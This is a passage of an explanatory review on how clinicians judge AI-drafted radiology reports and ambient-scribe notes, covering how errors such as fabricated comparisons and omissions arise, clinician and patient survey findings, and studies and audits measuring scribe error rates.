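# Clinician Trust in AI-Generated Medical Reports: What Evidence Is Needed Before Accepting Them

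## What is an AI-generated medical report, and what does accepting one involve?

An AI-generated medical report is a clinical document that software has written, wholly or partly, for a clinician to read, correct and sign. The clinician accepts the draft by signing it, which makes it part of the patient's record and makes the clinician responsible for its contents.

Hospitals adopt the software mainly to save time. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, cite a Royal College of Radiologists estimate that the United Kingdom has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. Outside radiology, doctors more often complain about typing, which takes up part of their evenings and makes them look away from the patient.

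These documents serve different purposes. A radiology report describes what a scan shows. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes it as the main channel from the radiologist to the other clinicians treating the patient. Most of the research is on chest X-rays, but the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* also covers drafts for brain CT scans and bronchoscopies. A visit note records what the patient reported during a consultation, what the examination found, what the clinician concluded and what happens next. A discharge summary condenses a hospital stay for whoever takes over the patient's care. A reply to a patient answers a written question, and the patient usually has no medical training and no access to the material behind the answer.

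A treatment plan differs from the other documents, which mostly restate something that already exists, such as an image, a conversation or a chart. A reader can in principle check those drafts against their sources. A plan recommends a drug, a dose or an operation, and no recording or image contains the right answer.

### From scan to text

Northwestern Medicine, a twelve-hospital health system based in Chicago, uses a model that drafts reports for X-rays of every part of the body. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. When the X-ray machine finishes, a server collects the new images, one earlier study for comparison, and a short text that gives the name of the procedure, the reason for the examination, the time since the earlier study, and the name of the radiologist who will read the case.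 The software crops the black borders and tiles the images into a single square of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with new images on the right and old ones on the left.

An image encoder, a neural network with 86 million parameters, then converts that square into numbers that summarise its visual features. A small language model takes those numbers together with the text and writes the report piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what it has written so far. The whole process takes a median of three seconds. The draft then appears as pre-filled fields in the program the radiologists already use for dictation.

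The model learned to do this from past images paired with the reports radiologists wrote about them. Newer systems train on far more data. Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model from Harrison.ai that no regulator has cleared for clinical use, learned from about 6.5 million studies. Mall and colleagues first trained a language model on radiology reports, then trained an image encoder to match pictures with descriptions, and then tuned the combined model on question-and-answer conversations about real cases. For the matching stage, they added wrong descriptions that read almost like the right one but differ on a clinically important point, so that the encoder could not rely on surface wording.

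Errors can enter at any of these steps. The input may be incomplete. At Northwestern, an alert system built on the drafts flagged six cases that did not meet its criteria, because the patient's location and earlier readings had reached the electronic record late. The encoder may miss something in the image. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows a draft by one model, Lingshu, that leaves out a large collapsed lung in a 26-year-old man.

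The language model can make mistakes even when the encoder has worked correctly, because it produces what reports usually contain. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) shows drafts with phrases such as "interval increase" and "unchanged position" although the model had received no earlier study. Lim and colleagues also found invented comparisons and, in one draft, an invented conversation with a physician. The models probably copy such phrases from radiologists' reports, which are full of them because radiologists compare new images with old ones and phone colleagues about urgent findings.

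None of this is visible in how a draft is written. Three chest radiologists rated AI drafts and human reports without knowing which was which. They found the language clear in 88% of Lingshu's drafts and 78% of the human reports, but judged only 41% of Lingshu's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 74% of the human reports.

### From sound to note

An ambient scribe turns a conversation into a clinical note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, divides the process into stages, each of which works only on the output of the stage before. A phone or laptop picks up the voices in the room and converts the sound into numbers. Speech-recognition software converts the numbers into the most probable sequence of words, and further software labels who was speaking. A large language model then turns the labelled transcript into a note, following instructions about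 the format. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* evaluates Note Buddy, a scribe at Singapore General Hospital that works this way and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model. The same recording can also yield referral letters and summaries for the patient (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026, *For the record*), so one mishearing can end up in several documents.

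An AI scribe doesn't capture findings that nobody says aloud. If a doctor presses on an abdomen, finds it soft and moves on without comment, the scribe has no information about that exam to include in the report.

In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) distinguish transcription errors in which software drops, swaps or adds words from those in which it assigns words to the wrong speaker. Some errors are harmless because they are absurd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Other errors look sensible, such as one described by O'Kane and colleagues, in which a system changed an instruction to wear an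 orthodontic facemask for at least sixteen hours a day into at least ten minutes. Software also tends to omit an "mm-hm" or "uh-uh" that is the patient's whole answer.

A wrong speaker label can change the meaning of a transcript even when every word is correct. The doctor's question can become the patient's complaint, or a mother's cancer can become her daughter's. The language model then condenses the transcript. It may record a symptom as present when the patient denied it, or keep a dose that the doctor corrected two minutes later. It also drops some transcript errors. In simulated consultations that Kuhn summarises, about a fifth of these errors reached the note. The cardiology clinic once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about their cancer history.

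### One draft, from generation to signature

Take an invented case. A woman of 71 comes to an emergency department at night after three days of fever and cough, and a radiographer takes one frontal chest X-ray. It shows a hazy patch low in the right lung and, high in the left lung, a round nodule about a centimetre across. The hospital's archive holds a film from two years ago on which both lungs are clear, but the drafting software does not receive it. A few seconds later this text is waiting in the radiologist's reporting window:

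> Hazy opacity in the right lower lung, unchanged from the previous examination. Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion.

The opacity is real, and the remarks about the heart and fluid around the lungs are correct. But nothing in the source supports "unchanged from the previous examination". This kind of fabrication, often called a hallucination in the literature, is dangerous here because a patch that has been in the lung for two years is probably a scar, whereas a new patch in a feverish patient is probably pneumonia and needs treatment.

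The phrase is a fabrication because the model had no basis for it, and it would still be one if the old film happened to show the same patch. Not all researchers define hallucination this way. Lim and colleagues count only statements that no single frontal film could justify, so they classify a reported collapsed lung that isn't there as a false-positive finding, not a hallucination. Rates from studies that use different definitions cannot be compared directly.

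The missing nodule is an omission: a clinically relevant fact in the source that the draft leaves out. It might be an early cancer.

The radiologist who opens the draft has the film at full resolution, the reason for the examination, the patient's record and, if she looks for it, the old film. But her window does not show whether the model received an earlier study, which part of the image led to which phrase, or whether "new" was nearly as probable as "unchanged". It also does not show how the software has performed on other women of this age with this kind of film, or whether the vendor updated it last week. Developers have tried to fill some of these gaps; Mall and colleagues, for instance, examine heat maps and confidence estimates.

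Other clinicians have less to check a report against. A doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note was in the room, but she may have only her memory of the visit to compare it with, because some products don't keep the audio. O'Kane and colleagues prefer automatic deletion where appropriate. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* (Heo, Lee and Chang, 2026) describes heart ultrasound models that go straight from video to a diagnosis, such as severe narrowing of the aortic valve, without the traced outlines or blood-flow curves a cardiologist would normally use to judge it. The cardiologist can make the measurements from scratch but has no intermediate steps from the model to inspect.

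A radiologist's trust in the software is her belief that its output is dependable, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Her reliance is what she does with the output: whether she accepts, edits or rejects it. The two can easily differ. She may rate the software poorly in a survey yet sign its draft almost unread at four in the morning with sixty films waiting, or rate it highly and still check every line.

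Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For this draft, that means keeping the opacity, the heart and the absence of fluid, striking "unchanged" and adding the nodule. Discarding the draft and dictating a new report would be safe for this patient, but a radiologist who did so every time would also be failing at appropriate reliance. Automation bias is the more serious failure. It is the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking, so that errors pass. Aidoc (2026), a vendor developing a chest X-ray drafter, lists it among the known risks of such software.

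Verification means checking the draft's statements, before signing it, against the image, recording, record or literature they should rest on. The radiologist can catch and remove the fabricated "unchanged" in a few seconds by opening the archive. The omitted nodule is harder to catch because the draft has no sentence about it. She can confirm or correct every line and still miss the nodule unless she reads the film as she would have without a draft. O'Kane and colleagues make the same point about scribes, noting that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent to catch an omission.

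It is hard to tell from outside how much of this happens in practice. At Northwestern, the typical chest draft changed by about 31 words for every hundred the model had written, and drafts for other body parts by about 63, so radiologists there clearly do more than click to accept. But these figures count changes of style and changes of diagnosis alike. Reporting times are also hard to interpret. Samir Abboud, the head of emergency radiology there, told Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* that a report used to take him as little as 75 seconds and now takes about 45. The total time doesn't show whether the 30 seconds saved came only from dictation, which would be harmless, or partly from examining the images, which might not be.

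The phrase "human-in-the-loop", common in descriptions of these products, also leaves unclear what accepting a report involves. Heo and colleagues define it as a workflow in which clinicians explicitly verify, modify or approve AI output before it enters the final report. Under this definition, a clinician can approve the output without verifying or modifying it.

### Three questions inside "can I trust this?"

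A radiologist who wonders whether she can trust a draft report may be asking whether the system works well on average, whether this particular report is right, or whether anyone will notice if the system gets worse. People tend to answer one of these questions and treat the others as settled.

Testing measures how well a system performs on average. Evaluators run the system on many cases and report how often its results agree with a reference. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, radiologists rated drafts by the commercial model AIRead acceptable more often than reports by human radiologists (84.5% against 74.3%), though two of the paper's authors hold shares in the company that makes AIRead. Authorisation relies on this kind of evidence and varies by place. For example, a system from a2z Radiology AI (2026) that drafts CT reports has a European CE mark but no clearance from the US Food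 and Drug Administration.

At Northwestern, radiologists' colleagues rated 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. A radiologist had already read the film and corrected the text of each draft. The study was not randomised, but its result is reassuring about radiologists working with the software, though it does not show how good the raw drafts were.

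An average also says rather little about the draft on the screen. Suppose 95 drafts in a hundred are free of serious error. Then the radiologist knows, before she looks, that there is a one-in-twenty chance of a serious error in this one, which tells her how worried to be and nothing about where to look. And the chance is not the same for every patient. In the 478 cases that Lim and colleagues collected, ten patients had miliary nodules, a scatter of tiny spots through the lungs, and none of the five models reported them in any of the ten, AIRead included. (The radiologists missed all ten as well. The reference was a CT scan, and a plain film may simply not show the spots.)

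To know whether this document is right, a person with access to the source has to check it. A good test record can't replace that check, because a false statement such as "unchanged from the previous examination" is still false even if the software's other thousand drafts that month were perfect. But a check covers only one document. The radiologist who corrects this draft protects one patient, and nobody else learns from her correction unless someone collects it.

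Audits check whether an AI system's performance has declined. Software that passed its tests in January can do worse in June because the hospital bought a new X-ray machine, the mix of patients changed, or the vendor released an update. A single radiologist would struggle to notice. If serious errors rise from two in a hundred drafts to four, someone who reads fifty films in a shift will see about two instead of one, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary bad shift. Detecting the rise requires pooling data from many shifts and readers. Northwestern's system collects data that can be used for this, logging every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. Huang and colleagues call for longer follow-up to find out whether performance drifts.

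If the log shows radiologists changing fewer words over a year, the drafts may have improved, or the radiologists may be checking them less carefully. Someone still has to re-examine the images to find out which.

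## What do clinicians and patients say they need?

Clinicians give fairly consistent answers when researchers ask what would make them trust an AI system. They want to know which patients' data it was trained on and when it tends to be wrong, and they want to be able to overrule it. Patients' answers vary more. Many want to know when AI is used in their care, while others consider its use a matter for the doctor.

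Most of these interviews and surveys concern clinical decision support (software that warns a clinician of a risk or recommends an action), and only a few concern drafted documents. This matters because an alert usually contains one recommendation, while a draft report may contain a dozen statements, any of which can be wrong.

### Understanding and reliability

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 doctors, nurses and other clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital system in Atlanta, in early 2025. Most worked in intensive care or emergency departments, and 39% had used AI in clinical practice. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

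The gap of 32 percentage points is weak evidence for Darla and colleagues' view that trust depends on transparency. The two figures come from different questions, and neither can be used to predict how a doubter would react to seeing how the software works, which might reassure her or confirm her doubts. All 57 respondents called transparency important, which doesn't help a developer decide what to show them.

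Three quarters of respondents said they would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care, and 44% for an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The scenarios varied the patient but not the software, so the drop probably reflects the higher stakes or a belief that software judges sicker patients less well. Clinicians who trust a system on routine cases may not trust it on urgent ones.

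### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians familiar with AI tools. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports that these clinicians considered accuracy alone insufficient and wanted a certainty score with each prediction. They valued feature importance scores, which show how much each piece of patient data contributed to a prediction, because these drew attention to relevant characteristics. They found examples of similar patients less helpful because patients with similar records can have very different outcomes.

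More recent interviews add to this, and the requests come down to six:

- Training population. Clinicians want to know which patients the system learned from, how many there were and whom the developers left out. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. One clinician asked whether a model that had learned only from patients at one stage of cancer spread would still suit a patient at the next. Mingels also cites a tool for estimating the risk that breast cancer returns after treatment, which gave inadequate recommendations when people used it to choose the first treatment.
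- Performance on patients like mine. Developers often report the area under the curve, a single number for how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it across all possible cut-offs. One of the Dutch clinicians objected that a model scoring 0.88 can still be a poor one for a specific question. Clinicians preferred sensitivity (the share of affected patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of unaffected patients it clears), and they wanted to know what counts as good enough to act on. Radiologists in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* also wanted an independent body to assess the software, and then to test it themselves on thousands of mammograms.
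- Known failures. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays daily for four years. One said they had learned what the software often gets wrong and check those findings again. A new user doesn't have this knowledge, and an update to the software could make it obsolete. Written warnings often don't fill the gap. The Dutch AI experts called them too vague, and said that developers lack the clinical background to write them alone.
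- Confidence. A Thai radiologist named heat maps and confidence levels as the most useful information on the screen. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found that clinicians at a Danish online psychiatry clinic valued a plot showing how uncertain the model was about each possible treatment. Kelly and colleagues also warn that a model can be confidently wrong.
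- Reasons for this output. The Danish clinicians liked seeing which of a patient's answers counted for a prediction and which against it, because they reason in a similar way themselves. At Emory, 7 of 11 interviewees preferred an alert with a full explanation and a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation.
- The power to override. A nurse practitioner at Emory said that a supportive tool has to let the clinician overrule its recommendation. This is easy to grant for a draft report, since the clinician can delete any sentence. It is harder for software that acts by itself, such as a brain implant that adjusts its own electrical stimulation.

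Information about training data, average performance and known failures describes the system as a whole, while confidence estimates and reasons are meant to describe the individual case.

Clinicians also need to be able to trace each statement in a draft report to its source, which matters less for an alert. Some clinicians ask for something close to this. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) quotes an HIV clinician who saw an entry about injection drug use on a screen and wanted to know how old the information was. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an opinion piece for clinicians, advises them to ask generative AI vendors how the output is grounded in source information, how they assess fabrications and how they manage updates.

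Clinicians also raise more practical concerns about drafted notes. One intensive care doctor in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* would use a scribe if it gave a clear summary that needed minimal editing, and otherwise probably wouldn't. A family doctor in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a review of interview studies, worried about no longer writing notes. Information about the software wouldn't address this concern, because the doctor's worry was about losing the thinking about what findings mean that comes with writing a note.

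The format of the information matters too. Mingels showed participants three descriptions of the same model. The Model Card was a short technical summary in a format Google devised for developers. The Model Facts sheet borrowed its format from the boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks. The third description followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in journals. Participants liked the Model Card least and the first page of Model Facts most, although Model Facts omitted the size of the training data and the list of excluded patients. The ranking is tentative because participants saw only one example of each format, in a fixed order.

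They agreed more clearly on where the information should be. They wanted a brief summary inside the software they already use, with further detail for anyone who wants it. Several said they or their colleagues wouldn't have time to read more, and some expected colleagues to ignore disclaimers and pop-up warnings. This makes the problem hard to solve with documentation, because the busiest clinicians are the least likely to read beyond the summary.

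### How much explanation is enough?

Clinicians disagree most about the reasons an AI tool gives for its output. In 2025, Wu and colleagues ran a study with 16 participants, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers, at an HIV clinic in South Carolina. The participants tried a mock-up of a tool for predicting viral failure, which is when treatment no longer controls the virus. It showed three example patients at low, medium and high risk, with the factors behind each rating. The risk levels were fixed illustrations, and no model was running.

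One clinician would open the explanation only if the software's rating differed from their own. Wu and colleagues describe this as a general pattern but quote only this clinician in support. Others wanted the breakdown for a different purpose. One imagined a patient with a 67% risk, partly due to homelessness, and said a social worker could then try to find the patient housing. The same clinician had little use for the risk score alone because the patient's viral load already gave a good idea of the risk.

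Asking for reasons only after a disagreement is a sensible way to save time, but it misses every case where the clinician and the software make the same mistake. If the radiologist in the earlier example overlooks the nodule that the draft omits, she sees no disagreement and won't ask for the software's reasons.

Some clinicians care little about explanations. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain signals and adjust stimulation in response. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm. Only three asked, without prompting, for formal explanation methods such as feature importance. Participants were more interested in whether the training data represented their patients,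 whether the device would stay within safe limits and whether patients would get better. Several compared AI with deep brain stimulation, a treatment that works although nobody fully understands how.

*Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) reports something similar from interviews with 19 people, nearly all health professionals in cancer care. Participants did not see a lack of explanation as a significant obstacle when AI helps diagnose from images. A possible reason is that radiologists can look at the image themselves. The HIV clinicians were judging a prediction about the future, which they couldn't check by looking, so the reasons behind it were more useful to them. If that is right, clinicians will want more explanation for a treatment plan than for an X-ray report.

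### Do patients want to be told?

Patients differ widely on whether they want to know that AI was used. A man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said he doesn't ask a plumber which tools he uses, and he trusts his physician in the same way. Another participant wanted to know whether AI had been used so he could take into account its influence on the physician's opinion. Leaving the choice of tools to the physician only makes sense if the physician can tell a good tool from a bad one, and clinicians' own requests suggest that they often lack the information to do so.

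Patients who want information about AI tend to ask about results rather than algorithms. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, focus groups discussed AI that reviews scans, records visits and helps with messages. Participants wanted to know whether AI had made a finding and how accurate it was, and many wanted to be told before AI was used in their care. In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart care, some patients wanted to hear that the technology was safe and certified, while one only wanted to know whether the result was good or bad.

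In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, German focus groups split about evenly on whether a system that can't show its reasoning is acceptable if it performs better. Participants wanted developers to disclose training data and accuracy, but they weren't sure that transparency would help them trust an AI diagnosis of their own illness. Because they lacked technical knowledge, they considered the company's reputation a good guide.

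Some preferences may change as the technology becomes familiar. A member of the public in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a study from Northern Ireland, thought patients should have a choice while hospitals are still testing a system, but not after it has been shown to work. Many people have not heard of these systems. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, only 47% of respondents at a hospital had heard of AI that summarises medical records. Only 5% of the people invited took part, and most participants were comfortable with technology, so the real figure may be lower.

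### What disclosure does to satisfaction

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested the effect of disclosing who wrote a message. In late 2023 they sent surveys to 2,511 volunteers on a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded. The surveys covered three invented exchanges with a clinician: a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the others. The researchers varied the stated author (a human, AI or none) independently of the real one, so some participants read an AI reply labelled as human and others read a human reply labelled as AI.

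Participants preferred the AI's replies to the physicians'. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for the AI's replies, and their sense that someone cared for them 0.43 points higher. But an AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. With an AI label, 78% of responses expressed satisfaction, compared with 82% for a human label and 81% for no label.

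Disclosure therefore lowered ratings slightly, by less than half of the advantage that the AI's replies had over the physicians'. There was no sign that the drop depended on how serious the topic was. Participants gave similar ratings with a human label and with no label, and Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. A hospital that doesn't disclose its use of AI may thus leave patients believing that a human wrote the replies.

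The experiment by Cavalier and colleagues didn't measure whether patients would accept a wrong AI reply, because physicians had reviewed the replies for accuracy beforehand. It therefore doesn't test their suggestion that patients don't show automation bias, which they based on the finding that patients preferred replies they believed came from their clinician. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which may be why people liked them. A long, warm reply with the wrong dose could have scored just as well. The sample also limits the result, since about 80% of the respondents whose education was on file had a college degree.

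In a follow-up survey, 893 participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, which a third ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." This wording is vague, since it could describe a reply that software only spell-checked or one that it wrote almost entirely. Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure despite its drawbacks because, they argue, patients have a right to relevant information about their care. Some jurisdictions require disclosure by law.

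### Treatment plans and errors in the record

In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists often agreed that clinicians should tell patients about AI at the point of care, especially when it contributes to diagnoses, treatment plans or portal messages. One advocate asked for a clear, plain-language explanation of how clinicians reach decisions about a patient's care. Physicians worried that mandatory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to their own paperwork, and a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for their choice of suture.

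The suture comparison is less convincing for a treatment plan, because patients don't usually choose their sutures but have to agree to a plan and often carry it out themselves by taking the drugs and coming back for tests. To decide, a patient needs to know what the plan is for, what the alternatives are and why the clinician prefers this one. Telling her that AI suggested it gives her none of this information, though it may prompt her to ask for it.

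Patients can also find errors in their own records. They know which drugs they take, which relative had cancer and usually what the doctor told them to do. An orthodontic patient who remembers agreeing to wear a facemask for sixteen hours a day could question a note that says ten minutes. To do so, she needs to see the note, understand it and know whom to contact about a correction. Knowing that software wrote the first draft might give her a reason to read it closely. But a patient at home can't tell whether an X-ray report has missed a nodule, and the German participants didn't feel able to judge the quality of AI in diagnosis.

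### Preferences and decisions

These studies rely on volunteers, who may be more interested in AI than their colleagues. Mingels invited 26 clinicians and interviewed eight. Many participants also judged mock-ups, and people don't always choose what they say they value. The Emory interviewees all stressed that explainability is important, yet 8 of 11 preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. They may have cared more about the reasons for a recommendation than about its source, but the preference is hard to interpret because the alerts differed in several ways.

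More importantly, a clinician can get everything she asks for and still make the wrong decision. A heat map and a confidence score might help the radiologist reject the fabricated "unchanged", or make her more comfortable signing the report. Interviews can't show which, so researchers would have to give clinicians correct and incorrect drafts, with and without the extra information, and count how many of each they accept. Röber and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not help people identify wrong predictions.

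Clinicians can trust an AI tool without having the information they need. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, one physician assumed that the scribe accurately recorded visits in languages the physician didn't speak.

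## How often are the drafts wrong, and in what ways?

Scribe notes often contain errors that could affect a patient's care, but the measured rate depends on what a study counts as an error, what it divides by and how strict its reviewers are. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted the errors in one set of notes, then measured how much the result changed when they gave the reviewers different instructions. They did the study at Composo and build evaluation tools commercially, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they have released their prompts, their findings and the supporting passages from the transcripts.

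### What "one note in three" counts

Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes (A, B and C) on 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. In 57, British clinicians saw actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

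AI models did almost all the searching and checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or an omission, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model found 13,678 candidate errors and discarded 7,780 as unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each checked the remaining 5,898 against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 candidates, about a tenth of those checked.

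"One note in three" refers to the 177 of 565 notes (31.3%) with at least one surviving candidate. A note with one invented date counts the same as the worst note, which had 18 surviving candidates. The 618 candidates also include duplicates, because several passes could report the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors, though another way of grouping the candidates gives 352 to 529.

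Errors appeared in 21% of notes from Scribe A, 40% from Scribe B and 42% from Scribe C. Scribe A received written transcripts while B and C worked from audio, so A's lower error rate doesn't show that it is the best product.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. One, an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld candidates, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12. But they also accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in, so their agreement is not strong support for the models' decisions. They may have turned down only one of the 46 items because nearly everything they saw was a real error, or because clinicians tend to agree when a possible error is pointed out to them.

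The test was also harder than some real deployments, because the scribes had no patient record to take a name, sex or date from. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

### What the scribes got wrong

The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B's note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Scribe B halved a dose of paracetamol in another note. Scribe C replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned.

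Another 93 findings were invented identities. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and one whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In these cases the scribes filled a gap with a specific detail when they could have marked it as unknown. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often the scribes marked gaps as unknown.

Scribes B and C also included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet Scribe C's note has an examination section that describes the patient's rash. The description came from what the patient said, but a doctor who reads the note later will assume that a colleague saw the rash. In 32 findings, the note recorded a test as done when the clinician had only planned it. One was a heart tracing that the patient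 still had to book.

Some errors came from one product's format. Scribe A accounted for all 53 findings that a note had left out the diagnosis the clinician told the patient.

One error fitted none of the categories in Fox and colleagues' scheme. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately changed their mind: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note reads "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made a similar mistake with the same consultation. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and might conclude that the note was right unless she read the next few words. This example comes from a single consultation, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

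Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings (77%) as critical, meaning that the error would plausibly change what a clinician does or put the patient at risk. That percentage doesn't apply to all scribe errors, because the models had already removed most of the minor ones.

### The same notes under a looser standard

To see how much the strict instructions mattered, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again. This time it was told to keep a candidate error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

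Claude Opus 5 accepted 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the looser ones. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the same notes under the strict instructions.

The same notes could have produced a figure of "more than half of notes" or "nearly all notes" instead of "one note in three". The strict figure is closer to the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, and the loose figure is closer to the share that a careful colleague would want to edit. The strict figure probably underestimates the real errors, because both clinicians accepted every rejected candidate error they saw, and the count omits any error that the twelve passes missed or that the first model wrongly classified as unimportant.

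### Ontario's purchasing tests

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province chose scribes for its doctors. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. Medical professionals then compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The auditor went through their comments on the 20 vendors that won approval and found at least one kind of inaccuracy for every vendor:

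- Nine vendors' notes contained fabrications. Some added a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned, and the evaluators also found "no masses found" in notes of visits where the subject never came up.
- Twelve vendors' notes named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen vendors' notes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

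These figures count vendors, so they are a poor measure of how often a given note is wrong. If every note had a 26% chance of containing a fabrication, about 45% of vendors would have at least one fabrication across two notes, which matches Ontario's result. With ten notes per vendor, that share would rise to about 95%, even though the software was no worse.

The tests may also have made the software look better than it is. Vendors generated and submitted the notes themselves, so they could have run a recording several times and picked the best result. They had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but no evaluator watched the systems generate them. The auditor doesn't report that any vendor cheated.

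Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points available to vendors in the purchase, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The errors came from tests on simulated visits before purchase, which harmed no patients. But Crawford is assuming that clinicians read the notes closely enough to catch the errors. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

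The products may have improved since the audit. Participants in a discussion of the audit cautioned that its findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 (C.D. Howe Institute, 2026). However, Fox and colleagues found the same kinds of errors in notes from June and August 2026, so newer scribes still make them.

### Do people write better notes?

An AI scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without a clinician's error rate for comparison, and Fox and colleagues had no human notes. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration compared AI and human notes in a 2026 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 people, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human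 clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored each note on ten qualities, such as accuracy and organisation, for a total of up to 50 points, without knowing who or what had written it.

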